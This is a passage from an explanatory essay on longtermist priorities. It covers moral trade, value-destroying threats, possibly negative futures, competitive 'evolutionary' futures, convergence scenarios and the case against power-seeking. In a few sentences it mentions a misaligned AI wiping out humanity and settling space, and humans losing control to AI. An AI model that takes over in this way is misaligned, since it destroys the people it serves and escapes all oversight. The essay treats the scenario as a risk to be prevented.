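But each owner would prefer everyone else to create civilisations while she kept her simulations. A contract that needed every signature would fail if a single person refused. If it needed only 90%, most people could expect their own signature to make no difference. Someone might alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good before anybody asked her to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours keeping governments that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. Such a government could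 also tax a minority to pay for things the minority considers worthless, so the minority would need some protection for its remaining resources.

A ruler with no one to trade with might still fund shared goods if she accepted "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that her choice is evidence of what similar agents in unreachable parts of the universe choose. If she chooses a good they all value, she can expect many of them to do the same. Like Christiano's case for cooperating with a copy of himself, this argument depends on how closely other agents' choices match one's own.

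Many people now give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so coordination would not make them give more. People may also coordinate on narrower goals. A nationalist who values her country's benefit 100 times as much as general flourishing would gain ten times as much from a deal among a billion compatriots as from one among ten billion people worldwide. Even a goal that everyone shares could be far from the correct one. For example, humans might fill space with happy humans when other kinds of mind could be much happier using the same resources.

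### Threats

People can also gain resources by threatening to do things that others consider terrible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, the world is probably worse in his view than if Alice had never existed.

Ordinary moral trade can encourage something similar. Ord notes that a person who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping someone will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop offering such payments if they make things worse. Refusing to deal is a less reliable defence against threats, because Alice might carry hers out if Bob refuses.

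Even a few carried-out threats can cancel the gains from trade. Let e be the share of resources people spend on carrying out threats, and let w be how heavily a unit of the resulting harm weighs against a unit of good. If people use all other resources well, the future is worth

(1 − e) − we

With e at 1%, this is 0.98 if good and bad weigh equally, and 0.89 if bad weighs ten times as much. If bad weighs a hundred times as much, the result is −0.01, which is worse than extinction. The weight could be that high because of a moral view that prioritizes preventing suffering, or because a given amount of resources can produce much more harm than compensating good.

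The formula optimistically assumes that people use all other resources well. Suppose people with the correct moral view control 1% of resources and everyone else creates nothing of value. If another 1% were used to carry out threats, the harm would cancel all the good, even if good and bad weigh equally. Threats can also do damage without anyone carrying them out. People with correct moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

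The law already forbids many threats, including threats of violence and some blackmail. Forethought doubts that the law can rule out every value-destroying threat, partly because threats are difficult to distinguish from hard bargaining. There is little public research on such threats, because writing about them could make them more common, and Forethought says it has not studied the problem in depth.

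### How the result depends on the correct moral view

The outcome of trade also depends on whether the correct moral view is bounded, meaning that it sets a limit on how good the future can be, or unbounded. If it is bounded, it matters whether the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit or applies separate limits to each, as with the easygoing views discussed earlier. The table gives Forethought's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.

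| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with one combined total; bads do not weigh very heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with one combined total; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with separate totals for goods and bads | Unlikely; the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Unbounded; bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain; unlikely unless others want compatible things | Unlikely unless others want compatible things |
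| Unbounded; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless others want compatible things |

The last entry for views with separate totals looks too optimistic. On some of these views, a tiny share of bad things can cancel half the achievable value, and cruelty or carelessness could easily produce that much harm even if nobody made threats. People who hold such a view would therefore have to use trade to remove almost every source of harm, which is much harder than securing a few galaxies of their own.

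Bounded views with one combined total take far fewer resources to satisfy. If a thousand different views each needed one galaxy to get close to their best future, together they would use only one in 20 million of the reachable galaxies. Forethought recommends giving such views a small share, since nobody knows which view is correct and everyone else would give up very little.

### Concentrated power and majority rule

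Trade can't promote the correct moral view if nobody with power holds it. Suppose each person with power has an independent 1% chance of holding it. With ten such people, there is about a 10% chance that at least one does. With a hundred, the chance is about 63%, and with a thousand it is nearly 100%.

The correct view's expected share of power is 1% in all three cases. If the value of the future were proportional to that share, concentrating power would not change the expected value. But trade can make the first few percent of power worth much more than the rest. If a single holder of the correct view were enough to secure 80% of the achievable value, the expected value would be about 0.08 with ten rulers and 0.8 with a thousand. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) made this argument in general terms, and MacAskill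 confirmed that he and Moorhouse had meant the same thing. The commenter added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average. Moorhouse replied that having more people with power might also mean more harm, which matters a great deal on views that give bads more weight.

A minority also needs permission to use the resources it gets. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly, even in galaxies the majority will never visit. Constitutional rights could prevent this by letting each group use its share as it likes. But the same rights could protect a group that creates suffering or prepares to carry out threats, so the rights would need exceptions for serious harm. Agreeing on these exceptions would be hard because groups disagree about what counts as harm.

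Tomasik thinks the easiest time to strike a bargain over dividing space is before anyone sends the first probes. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would take 55 million years to reach its centre, so nobody could easily check whether those in distant galaxies were keeping their promises. Forethought adds that people might be satisfied with modest resources before they become enormously rich, but may later want resources without limit. They also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, which could make them more willing to accept a fair process.

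An unbreakable early contract could make the signatories' mistakes permanent, which supporters of reflection want to avoid. A safer early agreement would settle how people will divide space and protect minorities, but let them decide later what to do with their shares.

### The choice between survival and values spreading

A low probability of convergence (c) favours spreading values over survival work only if futures without convergence are worth very little. Trade between people with different values could make those futures valuable.

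In this invented example, c is 0.05 and a minority with the correct view holds 1% of power. People have a 50% chance of being able to bargain without destructive threats. If they can't, the minority achieves 1% of the possible value. If they can, it achieves 80% when its wants are compatible with other people's, but only 2% when everyone wants ever more resources for incompatible ends. The chance of survival (S) is still 0.8. In the table, as in the earlier break-even calculation, changing values is ten times as hard as changing the chance of survival.

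| Improvement | Gain if wants are compatible | Gain if wants are incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival up by 0.001 | 0.00043 | 0.00006 |
| Chance of safe bargaining up by 0.001 | 0.00060 | 0.00001 |
| Minority's share of power up by 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.00011 |

If wants are compatible, protecting the conditions for bargaining is worth most, followed by survival. Winning more supporters adds little, because the minority needs only a small amount of power. If wants are incompatible, more supporters are worth almost twice as much as survival, because trade can do little to make up for a small share of power. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected gains are about 0.00030 from protecting bargaining, 0.00025 from survival and 0.00008 from more supporters. The first two are close enough that a modest difference in cost could reverse their order.

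If trade works, advocates don't need to convert most of the world, but they do need some people with power to reflect carefully and reach the correct view. Winning over the first few is especially valuable if nobody involved in the bargaining would otherwise hold that view. Advocates who persuade people with good arguments also avoid much of the objection that advocacy is zero-sum, and Tomasik thinks this kind of persuasion can fit within a compromise.

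## If the future may be bad: how the priorities change

A civilisation that spread suffering animals to other planets, or ran trillions of digital minds in misery, could be worse than extinction. Apart from destructive threats, the cases so far have left out this possibility, and L, the value of a future without convergence in the illustrative model, has never been negative. If L were negative, saving civilisation might do harm in expectation.

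### The model with a negative L

If a future that converges is still worth 1, the value of the future given survival is

K = c + (1 − c)L

With L at −0.1, K is positive only if the probability of convergence (c) exceeds about 9%. With L at −1, a future without convergence is as bad as the best future is good, and c must exceed 50%. With L at −10, c must exceed about 91%.

The table shows the gain from raising each quantity by 0.001 when c is 0.2 and the chance of survival (S) is 0.8.

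| Value without convergence (L) | Survival up by 0.001 | Convergence up by 0.001 | L up by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00020 | 0.00080 | 0.00064 |
| −0.1 | 0.00012 | 0.00088 | 0.00064 |
| −1 | −0.00060 | 0.00160 | 0.00064 |

Reflection becomes more valuable as L falls, because convergence then replaces a bad future rather than one worth nothing. With L at −0.1, a point of survival is worth more than a point of convergence only if c exceeds about 89%. With L below −0.25, a point of survival is never worth more, however likely convergence is. Spreading values also remains useful, though the most useful form may be spreading concern for suffering, since preventing the worst treatment of powerless beings raises L most directly.

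These figures still assume that a good future can be reached. Some people think that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, and that any large civilisation would contain some such suffering. For them, no reachable future is better than extinction, so the value of a future that converges (H) is at most 0. If H is 0 and L is −1, raising the chance of survival has negative value whenever c is below 100%. Raising c by 0.001 is still worth 0.0008, and raising L by 0.001 is worth as much as before. On this view, there is no long-term case for survival work, but the case for reducing harm remains.

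### Why pessimists should not make extinction more likely

Critics of survival work who think K may be negative still argue firmly against trying to bring extinction about. Disruptive or violent action would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. It would also be a gross failure to cooperate with people who have other values, nearly all of whom want humanity to survive. A failed attempt might cause a catastrophe whose survivors had less trust and worse values than people have now. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against such an attempt.

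The model also leaves out everyone alive today, and many moral views forbid killing people whatever the expected benefits. So these critics recommend only that people who doubt the value of survival work focus on something else, such as preventing outcomes with enormous suffering, which other longtermists can also support.

### Indifference is likelier than malice

Whether K is negative depends on what future people will want. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first extrapolate from the present. Most humans seem to find their lives worth living, most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may have bad lives on average. Extrapolation settles very little, because the value of taking this mixture into space depends on how welfare is weighted. The result would be positive if each being's welfare counts in proportion to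 its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight.

Their main argument compares future people's preferences about the world with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. The two could be parallel, so that future people want what we would want; anti-parallel, so that they value exactly what we would disvalue; or orthogonal, so that they care about things we would consider neutral. Because there are so many possible preferences, people who drift away from ours are far more likely to end up with unrelated aims than with opposite ones. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips has no particular wish to prevent flourishing lives.

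If this is right, good futures contain people who deliberately use resources to create value, while hardly anyone in the other futures deliberately creates its opposite. L would then be much closer to zero than H in the model. If L is −0.01, survival is worth having once c exceeds about 1%.

Indifferent people can still do great harm as a side effect. People didn't invent factory farming to hurt chickens, and future people might likewise create sentient digital workers without caring how the workers feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, but they expect a little concern to be enough to prevent or outweigh most of the harm. Designers could probably remove most of the suffering without losing much productivity, and minds built purely for happiness might produce far more welfare than a worker's mind loses. If they produced 100 times as much per unit of resources, a civilisation would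 need to devote only about 1% of its resources to them to offset the workers' suffering.

But minds built for suffering could be just as efficient, and somebody might build them out of sadism or to carry out a threat. The argument holds only if altruists use far more resources than such people do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think they will, partly because most human preferences about others are kind and partly because they accept Christiano's argument that selection favours patience. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that give weight to welfare.

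### The option value of surviving

Another argument for survival doesn't require knowing whether K is positive. Our descendants will know more than we do. If they find that settling space would be bad, they can decide not to, whereas extinction would take the decision away from them. The benefit of leaving them the choice is called option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option not to settle space has little value, although it supports their conclusion. To decline, our descendants would have to understand the consequences, have good values and be unselfish enough to give up enormous resources. They would also have to be well coordinated, since a single group could start settling alone. Falling short on any of these could make the option worthless.

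The larger problem is that people good enough to make this decision would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for settling space, giving each kind of agent and each moral view a 50% chance.

| Moral view we would hold on reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
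|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that settling space was bad would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average by 2.5, to −1.25. The −100 does not change. Raising the chance that good agents are in control from 50% to 60% would add about 10, four times as much as the option to stay at home. In a separate calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put option value at 0.07 when the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

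Leaving the choice to future people has more option value for someone who trusts them and is unsure only about morality, because they could resolve that uncertainty. It has almost none for someone who worries that they won't care about morality. She should try to improve the choice they make by protecting reflection and preventing the wrong people from taking permanent control.

### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

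Brauner and Grosse-Holz add happiness and suffering on a single scale for most of their argument. Critics object that this leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers can be worse than one with a vast number of people in unrelieved agony and an even larger number whose lives are barely worth living. The second world has the higher total if it contains enough lives that are barely worth living.

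People who can't accept this may conclude that happiness cannot compensate for sufficiently intense suffering. Suppose that s units of suffering need h units of happiness to make up for them, where

h = s / (1 − s/m)

When s is half of m, it takes twice as much happiness as suffering to compensate. When s is 90% of m, it takes ten times as much happiness as suffering, and as s approaches m, the amount needed grows without limit. Nothing compensates for suffering beyond m. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that someone can accept ordinary trade-offs, such as a cold swim with friends, and still refuse a week of the worst possible torture, whatever the reward.

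Defenders of the simple sum reply that people cannot imagine very large amounts of happiness, so their refusal is poor evidence. Critics answer that people may be biased the other way, because evolution favours creatures who think life is worth its pain. Neither explanation shows which intuition is right. Views on which some suffering outweighs everything else also imply, awkwardly, that a mediocre world is better than an almost perfect one with the tiniest chance of such suffering.

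### Bad futures may be easier to reach

The critics have another objection, which doesn't depend on giving suffering extra weight. Even if a very good future needs several things to go right at once, a very bad one seems to need only one thing to go wrong. For example, a world with only intense pain is terrible, but a world with only mindless pleasure may not be especially good.

In an invented example, a future is worth 1 if five independent things go right, each with a 50% chance, and 0 otherwise. It has about a 3% chance of being worth 1. Suppose also that nobody wants a bad future, but there is a 10% chance that civilisation creates enough misery to subtract 1. The expected value is then about −0.07.

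One critic of *Better Futures* thinks the essays neglect the possibility that the future will be bad. Their toy model multiplies five factors that never fall below 0, so the result can't be negative. Yet a civilisation might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, ignore the interests of digital beings or punish wrongdoers excessively. If one of the factors could take any value between −1 and 1, the expected value would drop from about 0.03 to zero. Increasing the other factors, such as the size of civilisation, would then make bad futures worse by as much as it made good ones better. The critic infers that giving humanity more power could do harm.

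This is a fair objection to the toy model, but less so to the whole series, which also discusses threats and moral views that weigh bad things heavily. It matters most for someone whose estimate of K is already low. If she puts K between 5% and 10% before counting negative futures, a 5% to 9% chance of a future worth −1 would reduce it to zero.

Even very small probabilities can matter, as the case of wild animals shows. If humans survive, they might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, but they might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. A one-in-a-million chance of doing this on the scale of a million Earths adds one more Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all such suffering here. Nobody knows whether the actual probability is higher or lower than one in a million.

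### What would happen without humans

Someone who expects human settlement of space to go badly should still consider who might settle it instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect another species or an alien civilisation to have values further from ours, so they think pessimists should be less opposed to human survival.

How far the priorities change depends on the probability p that others would settle the region if humans died out, and on x, how many times as bad their settlement would be as ours. A pessimist should prefer human survival only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is 25%, the others have to be more than four times as bad. They would probably also start later and reach less of the universe, so they would have to be even worse than that. Human history gives little guidance, since it includes both widening moral concern and the growth of factory farming.

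A misaligned AI that wiped out humanity would probably settle space itself, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even pessimists have reason to work on AI alignment. Some critics, however, suspect that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

Humans might also find suffering elsewhere and relieve it. Using what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, in which case future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing harm. If altruists spend 40 times as much as people who want to do harm, civilisation would remove about twice as much harm as it deliberately created. Critics would assume a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, because well-meaning people may increase suffering by spreading life. With the other guesses unchanged, civilisation would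 then deliberately create about twice as much harm as it removed. The two amounts would be equal at about 21 to 1, and no evidence shows whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

Survival work, such as measures against pandemics or nuclear war, also prevents many disasters that would not cause extinction but might lead to worse values and more conflict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Survival work also often encourages countries to cooperate. Critics accept these benefits but point out that anyone who mainly wants cooperation could promote it directly.

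For pessimists, much of the case for reducing extinction risk rests on these side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves describe targeted work against extinction as roughly neutral for someone with stable, unusual values who cares mostly about preventing suffering. Five people who jointly set out to criticise the article disagreed about whether reducing extinction risk is good. One put the chance at 85% and another at 50%. A third put it at 30% for a button that only reduced extinction risk, but at 75% for the work people actually do. They were new to the subject, so their estimates are weak evidence, but the third person's are an example of how much can depend on side effects.

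### Convergence on growth or power

Civilisations might also converge on economic power or population size, if those that grow fastest displace the rest. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

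Competition among digital minds could work much faster, since people could easily copy and modify them. Minds that worked harder would spread, and they might lose anything that didn't help them compete, including consciousness in an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom. In space, groups that used all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory might gradually outcompete groups that used some for other things.

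It is hard to say how bad this would be, and Assadi leaves the question open. If consciousness disappeared, L would probably be close to zero. If the minds kept their feelings, L would depend largely on what made them productive. Assadi mentions that competition might favour greater joy in work and greater fear of performing badly. Joy would make L positive and fear could make it negative, but nothing about competition itself favours one over the other.

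Competitive pressures may be stronger than they look today. Countries keep many practices that seem to put them at an economic disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more than coal. These practices may persist because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for any one set of practices to win. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have much longer to eliminate such practices.

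Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. Separate states could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their rivals. If at least one of these is necessary, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

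where each probability assumes that the conditions before it are also absent. Assadi gives no numbers. If each factor is 50%, the result is 12.5%, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. To get it down to 1%, each of the three solutions would have to be about 78% likely in the absence of those before it. Forethought's view that future people could understand these forces and coordinate against them is a reason to think an evolutionary future avoidable, but it doesn't make the probability negligible.

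### What each strategy can do about competition

Survival work makes an evolutionary future more likely by keeping civilisation going. That is harmful if L is negative and of little use if L is close to zero.

Spreading values also achieves little while competition continues, if acting on those values puts a group at a disadvantage. A group that spends half its income on helping others will grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything. The more generous group might do better to compete as hard as its rivals until it is safe, and act on its values afterwards. Assadi notes that this could work if defence eventually becomes strong enough, but the group's values would have to survive a long period of behaving like everyone else.

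Reflection helps more, though people who know what is right may still be unable to do it. A government that discovered its digital workers were suffering might keep them working if it expected to lose a war otherwise. Moral agreement would make this problem easier to solve, because people with the same goals have less reason to cheat one another. So convergence could help end competition, provided it happened before competition had changed what people want.

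The most direct approach is to make agreements easier to keep. Countries could pay large deposits that they would lose by breaking a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it. The machines could be difficult to get right, because any country that helped to build one could try to hide a flaw in it. In a 2015 programming contest, for example, contestants had to write warhead-checking software that appeared to work properly but would accept fakes. The winning program passed objects containing very little nuclear material.

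A world government would avoid the need for such machines but could become a permanent tyranny. With no foreign rivals, it could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising. He also suspects that evolutionary futures are harder to prevent than more sudden dangers, because such futures are most likely if leaders have little control over history.

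### Limited good and unlimited bad

Some moral views limit how good the future can be but not how bad. On these views, survival can look terrible even if a bad future is extremely unlikely.

Suppose that one star system full of flourishing people is enough to reach the limit, which is worth 1, and that every star system full of misery counts for −1. Across the roughly 10²² reachable star systems, the best future is still worth only 1, but the worst is worth −10²². If the worst future has probability p and every other surviving future is perfect, survival is worth

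(1 − p) − p × 10²²

This is negative whenever p is above about one in 10²². Nobody could show that p is lower than one in a billion billion, and at that probability survival is worth about −10,000.

The premise that carries the argument is the lack of a matching limit on badness. If good things had no limit either, the best future would be worth 10²², and a one-in-a-hundred chance of it would easily outweigh a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of the worst. If badness stopped at −1, so small a chance of the worst future would hardly matter. Forethought gives an example of a view with an upper limit, on which the value of an outcome is

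V = f(total wellbeing)

and f could be the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off as wellbeing increases. The same curve also levels off at −1 as wellbeing falls, so it does not lead to the pessimistic result.

Forethought mentions that a limit on value helps to avoid fanaticism, which means sacrificing almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Someone who adopts a limit for that reason should want one on badness too, since otherwise a tiny chance of an enormous loss will determine all her decisions. But the argument applies in full to someone who limits goodness simply because a happy world seems good enough, and who still thinks that each additional victim of torture matters as much as the last.

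But it gives her little practical guidance. Halving p from one in a billion billion would be worth about 5,000 times as much as a perfect future, but nobody can tell which actions would do that. Even extinction might not bring p to zero, if aliens or a later species could create vast suffering in the same star systems. She can still try to prevent the possible causes of vast suffering that people can already identify, such as cruel rulers with permanent power, wars fought with threats of torture and digital workers whom nobody protects.

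## If the odds are unknown: weighing the cases against each other

Nobody knows which of these cases is true, but a planner can give each a probability and average over them. If she gives equal probability to odds of convergence (c) of 0.9 and of one in a billion, her average is 0.45. In the illustrative model, she should then value an extra 0.001 of survival (S) at 0.00045, which is half its value if she were sure of the higher odds and 450 million times its value if she were sure of the lower ones.

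Planning only for the most likely case is an easy mistake, and it can make survival work seem pointless when it isn't. If someone is 80% sure that convergence is hopeless but sees a 20% chance that the odds are 0.9, her average is 0.18, and survival work keeps a fifth of its value.

The average value of c is enough to value survival work because expected value in the model rises linearly with c. Valuing reflection takes more than the average, since people may be able to improve the odds of convergence only if convergence is a real possibility. The table assumes that they can raise c when it is 0.9 but not when it is one in a billion. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the value of a future without convergence (L) starts at 0 and is ten times as hard to change as S.

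| Chance that c is 0.9 | Survival up by 0.001 | Convergence up by 0.001, where possible | L up by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00045 | 0.00040 | 0.00004 |
| 10% | 0.00009 | 0.00008 | 0.00007 |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |

With these numbers, survival work beats values spreading unless she is about 92% sure that convergence is hopeless, and that confidence would be hard to justify. But if L were as easy to change as S, the threshold would fall to about 51%. And if futures without convergence were as bad as the best future is good, survival work would do harm on average even if she were only 50% sure.

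### Dividing the effort

*Should we expect moral convergence?* considers a shorter argument for the same conclusion: philosophy is so difficult that no argument could lower a reasonable person's probability of convergence below 1%, and 1% is enough for most people to support work against extinction. In the model, 1% is enough only if L is at least about 80 times as hard to change as S.

The author is reluctant to rely on a 1% probability that rests only on a fear of overconfidence. The author has much more sympathy for admitting that we have no idea whether convergence will happen and adopting a portfolio that invests significantly in both reducing extinction risk and improving the futures in which we survive.

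Ignorance of the odds alone doesn't justify splitting a budget. Someone who has probabilities, and who faces no diminishing returns in either kind of work, does best by spending everything on the better one. The usual reason to split is that the first projects in any field tend to achieve the most. Suppose that getting twice the results always takes four times the money, and that the whole budget would achieve twice as much in survival work as in improving surviving futures. The best split is then 80% to survival and 20% to improving surviving futures, which achieves about 12% more than spending everything on survival.

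This advice is for a whole community. A small donor hardly changes the returns to either kind of work, so she should look at how everyone else divides their money and give all of hers to the side they have neglected.

Someone who refuses to assign any probabilities has a different reason to divide her money. If she spends everything on survival and convergence is hopeless, she may achieve almost nothing. The same is true if she spends everything on spreading values and convergence was going to happen anyway. Dividing the money protects her from both mistakes, but part of it will probably be wasted.

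### Three scenarios

Pessimism about convergence can seem to recommend seeking power. If only a narrow range of futures is any good, and nobody else will come to share your values, you lose nearly everything unless you are in charge. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer this in Forethought's essay on convergence by comparing three scenarios, each of which assumes good conditions for reflection:

- **No convergence.** Beings with different preferences almost never come to share the correct view and act on it.
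- **Human convergence.** Humans generally converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
- **Broad convergence.** A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge.

Many people believe in human convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it the least plausible of the three, because anything strong enough to lead all humans to one narrow target, such as better arguments for the correct view, should lead other minds there too. The same objection applies to narrower versions, in which convergence is limited to your compatriots, followers of your religion or people sufficiently like you.

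The objection is much weaker if many different futures would be good enough. Humans who all wanted safety, freedom and happy families might then do well enough without agreeing on anything more exact. A planner should therefore still assign some probability to human convergence. This matters in practice because losing control to AI, compared with keeping it, does the most damage if humans would converge.

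Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should act much more on the assumption of broad convergence than on the assumption of none, mainly because of a calculation. Suppose there is no convergence, and you have one billionth of all global power. Suppose also that the future is on track to achieve one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. That is ten times your share, as it might be if other people's aims overlapped slightly with yours. Seeking power throughout your life might increase your share a hundredfold. That would raise the future's value to one millionth of what it would be if you had all the power, so you would have added about one part in a million.

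Now suppose there is broad convergence, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also one part in a million of the best future's value. Raising the value of surviving futures by a little over one part in a million on the same scale would add as much. MacAskill thinks that someone who devoted their life to either could do better than that. If so, the best ordinary work under broad convergence achieves more than very successful power-seeking does without convergence.

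### Testing the calculation

The calculation compares what people can achieve in each scenario, but a planner also has to weight each scenario by its probability. If no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, survival work has to raise the chance of survival by nine in 100,000 to match the hundredfold gain in power. If it is 99 times as likely, survival work has to raise that chance by almost one in 1,000, an increase few people could expect to achieve alone.

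The starting share of power matters even more. With eight billion people in the world, one billionth is eight times the average. Someone who runs a large AI company might have one millionth, or more. If she increased that a hundredfold, and the future were still worth ten times her share, she would add about one part in 1,000. To match this under broad convergence, she would have to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. So the calculation gives ordinary people a good reason not to seek power. It gives a much weaker reason to people who already have a lot of power, and they can do the most harm by seeking more. Anyone who wants to dissuade them has to rely mainly on the ethical and practical objections to power-seeking.

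A group can't easily get around the calculation by pooling its members' power. If nobody converges, people who agree today would want different things after reflection, and a group of 10,000 might have 10,000 separate aims.

It is hard to check whether one person can raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by ten percentage points, each would have contributed one in 100,000 on average. The next person to join would probably contribute less than that, and the risk would have to be at least ten percent to begin with. But a hundredfold gain in power is also ambitious. Most people who try for one will fail, and a tenfold gain would add only a tenth as much.

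Broad convergence is probably more important than it looks here, because the surviving futures in that scenario are assumed to be worth too little. If almost all of the future's expected value comes from broad convergence, MacAskill's overall estimate of 5% to 10% implies that those futures are worth more than 10% whenever the scenario's probability is below 50%. For instance, if the overall figure is 6% and broad convergence has a 20% chance, they are worth 30%, and the same gain in survival would add three parts in a million. The true figure is lower to the extent that trade makes the other scenarios valuable too.

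The last assumption is that one part in a million is worth the same in both scenarios. It is a fraction of a future you control completely if there is no convergence, and of the best future by a standard almost everyone would accept if there is broad convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat these two futures as equally valuable, but their other reason for concentrating on broad convergence is that the futures might not be.

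### Whether realism raises the stakes

MacAskill says he cares more about what happens if there is broad convergence. In that case, he expects that reflection would probably leave him with strong preferences about how to use the whole universe. If there is no convergence, he thinks his preferences after reflection would be closer to present-day common sense. Someone with preferences like that could get most of what they wanted from a small share of the resources, so a hundredfold gain in power would be worth little to them.

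MacAskill calls this reason much more debatable than the calculation, and it depends on what he expects to want. A subjectivist who expects to want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, would have no reason to think that less is at stake without convergence.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* describes the stronger claim that things only "really" matter if internalist moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral truths and believing them moves people to act. One version holds that every other view amounts to saying that nothing has moral value. If so, we would lose nothing by ignoring those views. The other version accepts that things have some value under those views, but holds that thousands or millions of times more is at stake if internalist realism is true.

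Either version could change a planner's priorities. Suppose she gives realism a 10% probability, and puts the odds of convergence at 30% if realism is true and 1% if it is false. Her average odds of convergence are 3.9%, below the break-even odds of 7.4%, so she should prefer spreading values to survival work. But if she thinks a thousand times as much is at stake under realism, realism gets about 99% of the weight in her decisions. Her effective odds then rise to almost 30%, so she should prefer survival work.

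Even then, realism wouldn't make survival the top priority in the model. A point of survival is worth more than a point of convergence only when c is above 80%. Someone who acts as if realism were true should therefore still want to know whether people would find the moral truth and care about it.

The author has "real sympathy" for the claim but expects few people to find it appealing, and thinks justifying it would take serious philosophical work. Many antirealists would reject it outright. A mother who decides that there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes doesn't usually conclude that her child's suffering matters a million times less than she thought.

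Multiplying by such large numbers is also risky. If a million-to-one ratio lets a view with a 10% probability dominate every decision, a billion-to-one ratio would let a much less likely view dominate. MacAskill is wary of even less extreme gambles. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the same utopia at twenty times the size. If value is proportional to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he finds choosing it problematic.

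### Comparing value across moral theories

A similar claim about stakes could still justify maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi point out that the rule relies on Dichotomy, the assumption that almost every future is either close to worthless or very good. Uncertainty about Dichotomy normally counts against the rule. Someone who thinks Dichotomy and an even spread of values from 0 to 1 are equally likely should expect at least a 40% chance of a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so the possible futures no longer fall into two groups.

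A defender could reply that the best futures are far more valuable if Dichotomy is true, so only those cases matter. On this argument, if civilisations are not drawn towards near-best futures, realism is probably false, and less is at stake if realism is false. MacAskill and Assadi find it hard to assess whether less would be at stake, but they reject the argument anyway because realism doesn't guarantee that civilisations are drawn to good futures. Future leaders who expected moral arguments to change their minds could irreversibly commit their resources to their original aims in advance.

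To say that more is at stake on one theory than another, we also need to put their values on one scale. MacAskill and Assadi list several ways to do this. We could assume that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same on every theory, or assume this of the difference between an outcome of zero value and either the best outcome or the worst. We could assume that value varies equally across outcomes on every theory. Or we could choose two specific outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, and assume that the difference in value between them is the same on every theory. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and even about whether such comparisons mean anything.

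The choice of method can matter enormously. Suppose that on one theory, value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing galaxies, up to the 20 billion that humanity might reach, while on another, a single flourishing galaxy is as good as the future can get. One method treats the distance between zero and the best outcome as equal on both theories, so the same amount is at stake on each. A second method treats the value of the first flourishing galaxy as equal, so 20 billion times as much is at stake on the first theory. Someone who gives that theory a 1% probability should give it 1% of the weight in her decisions under the first method, and practically all of it under the second.

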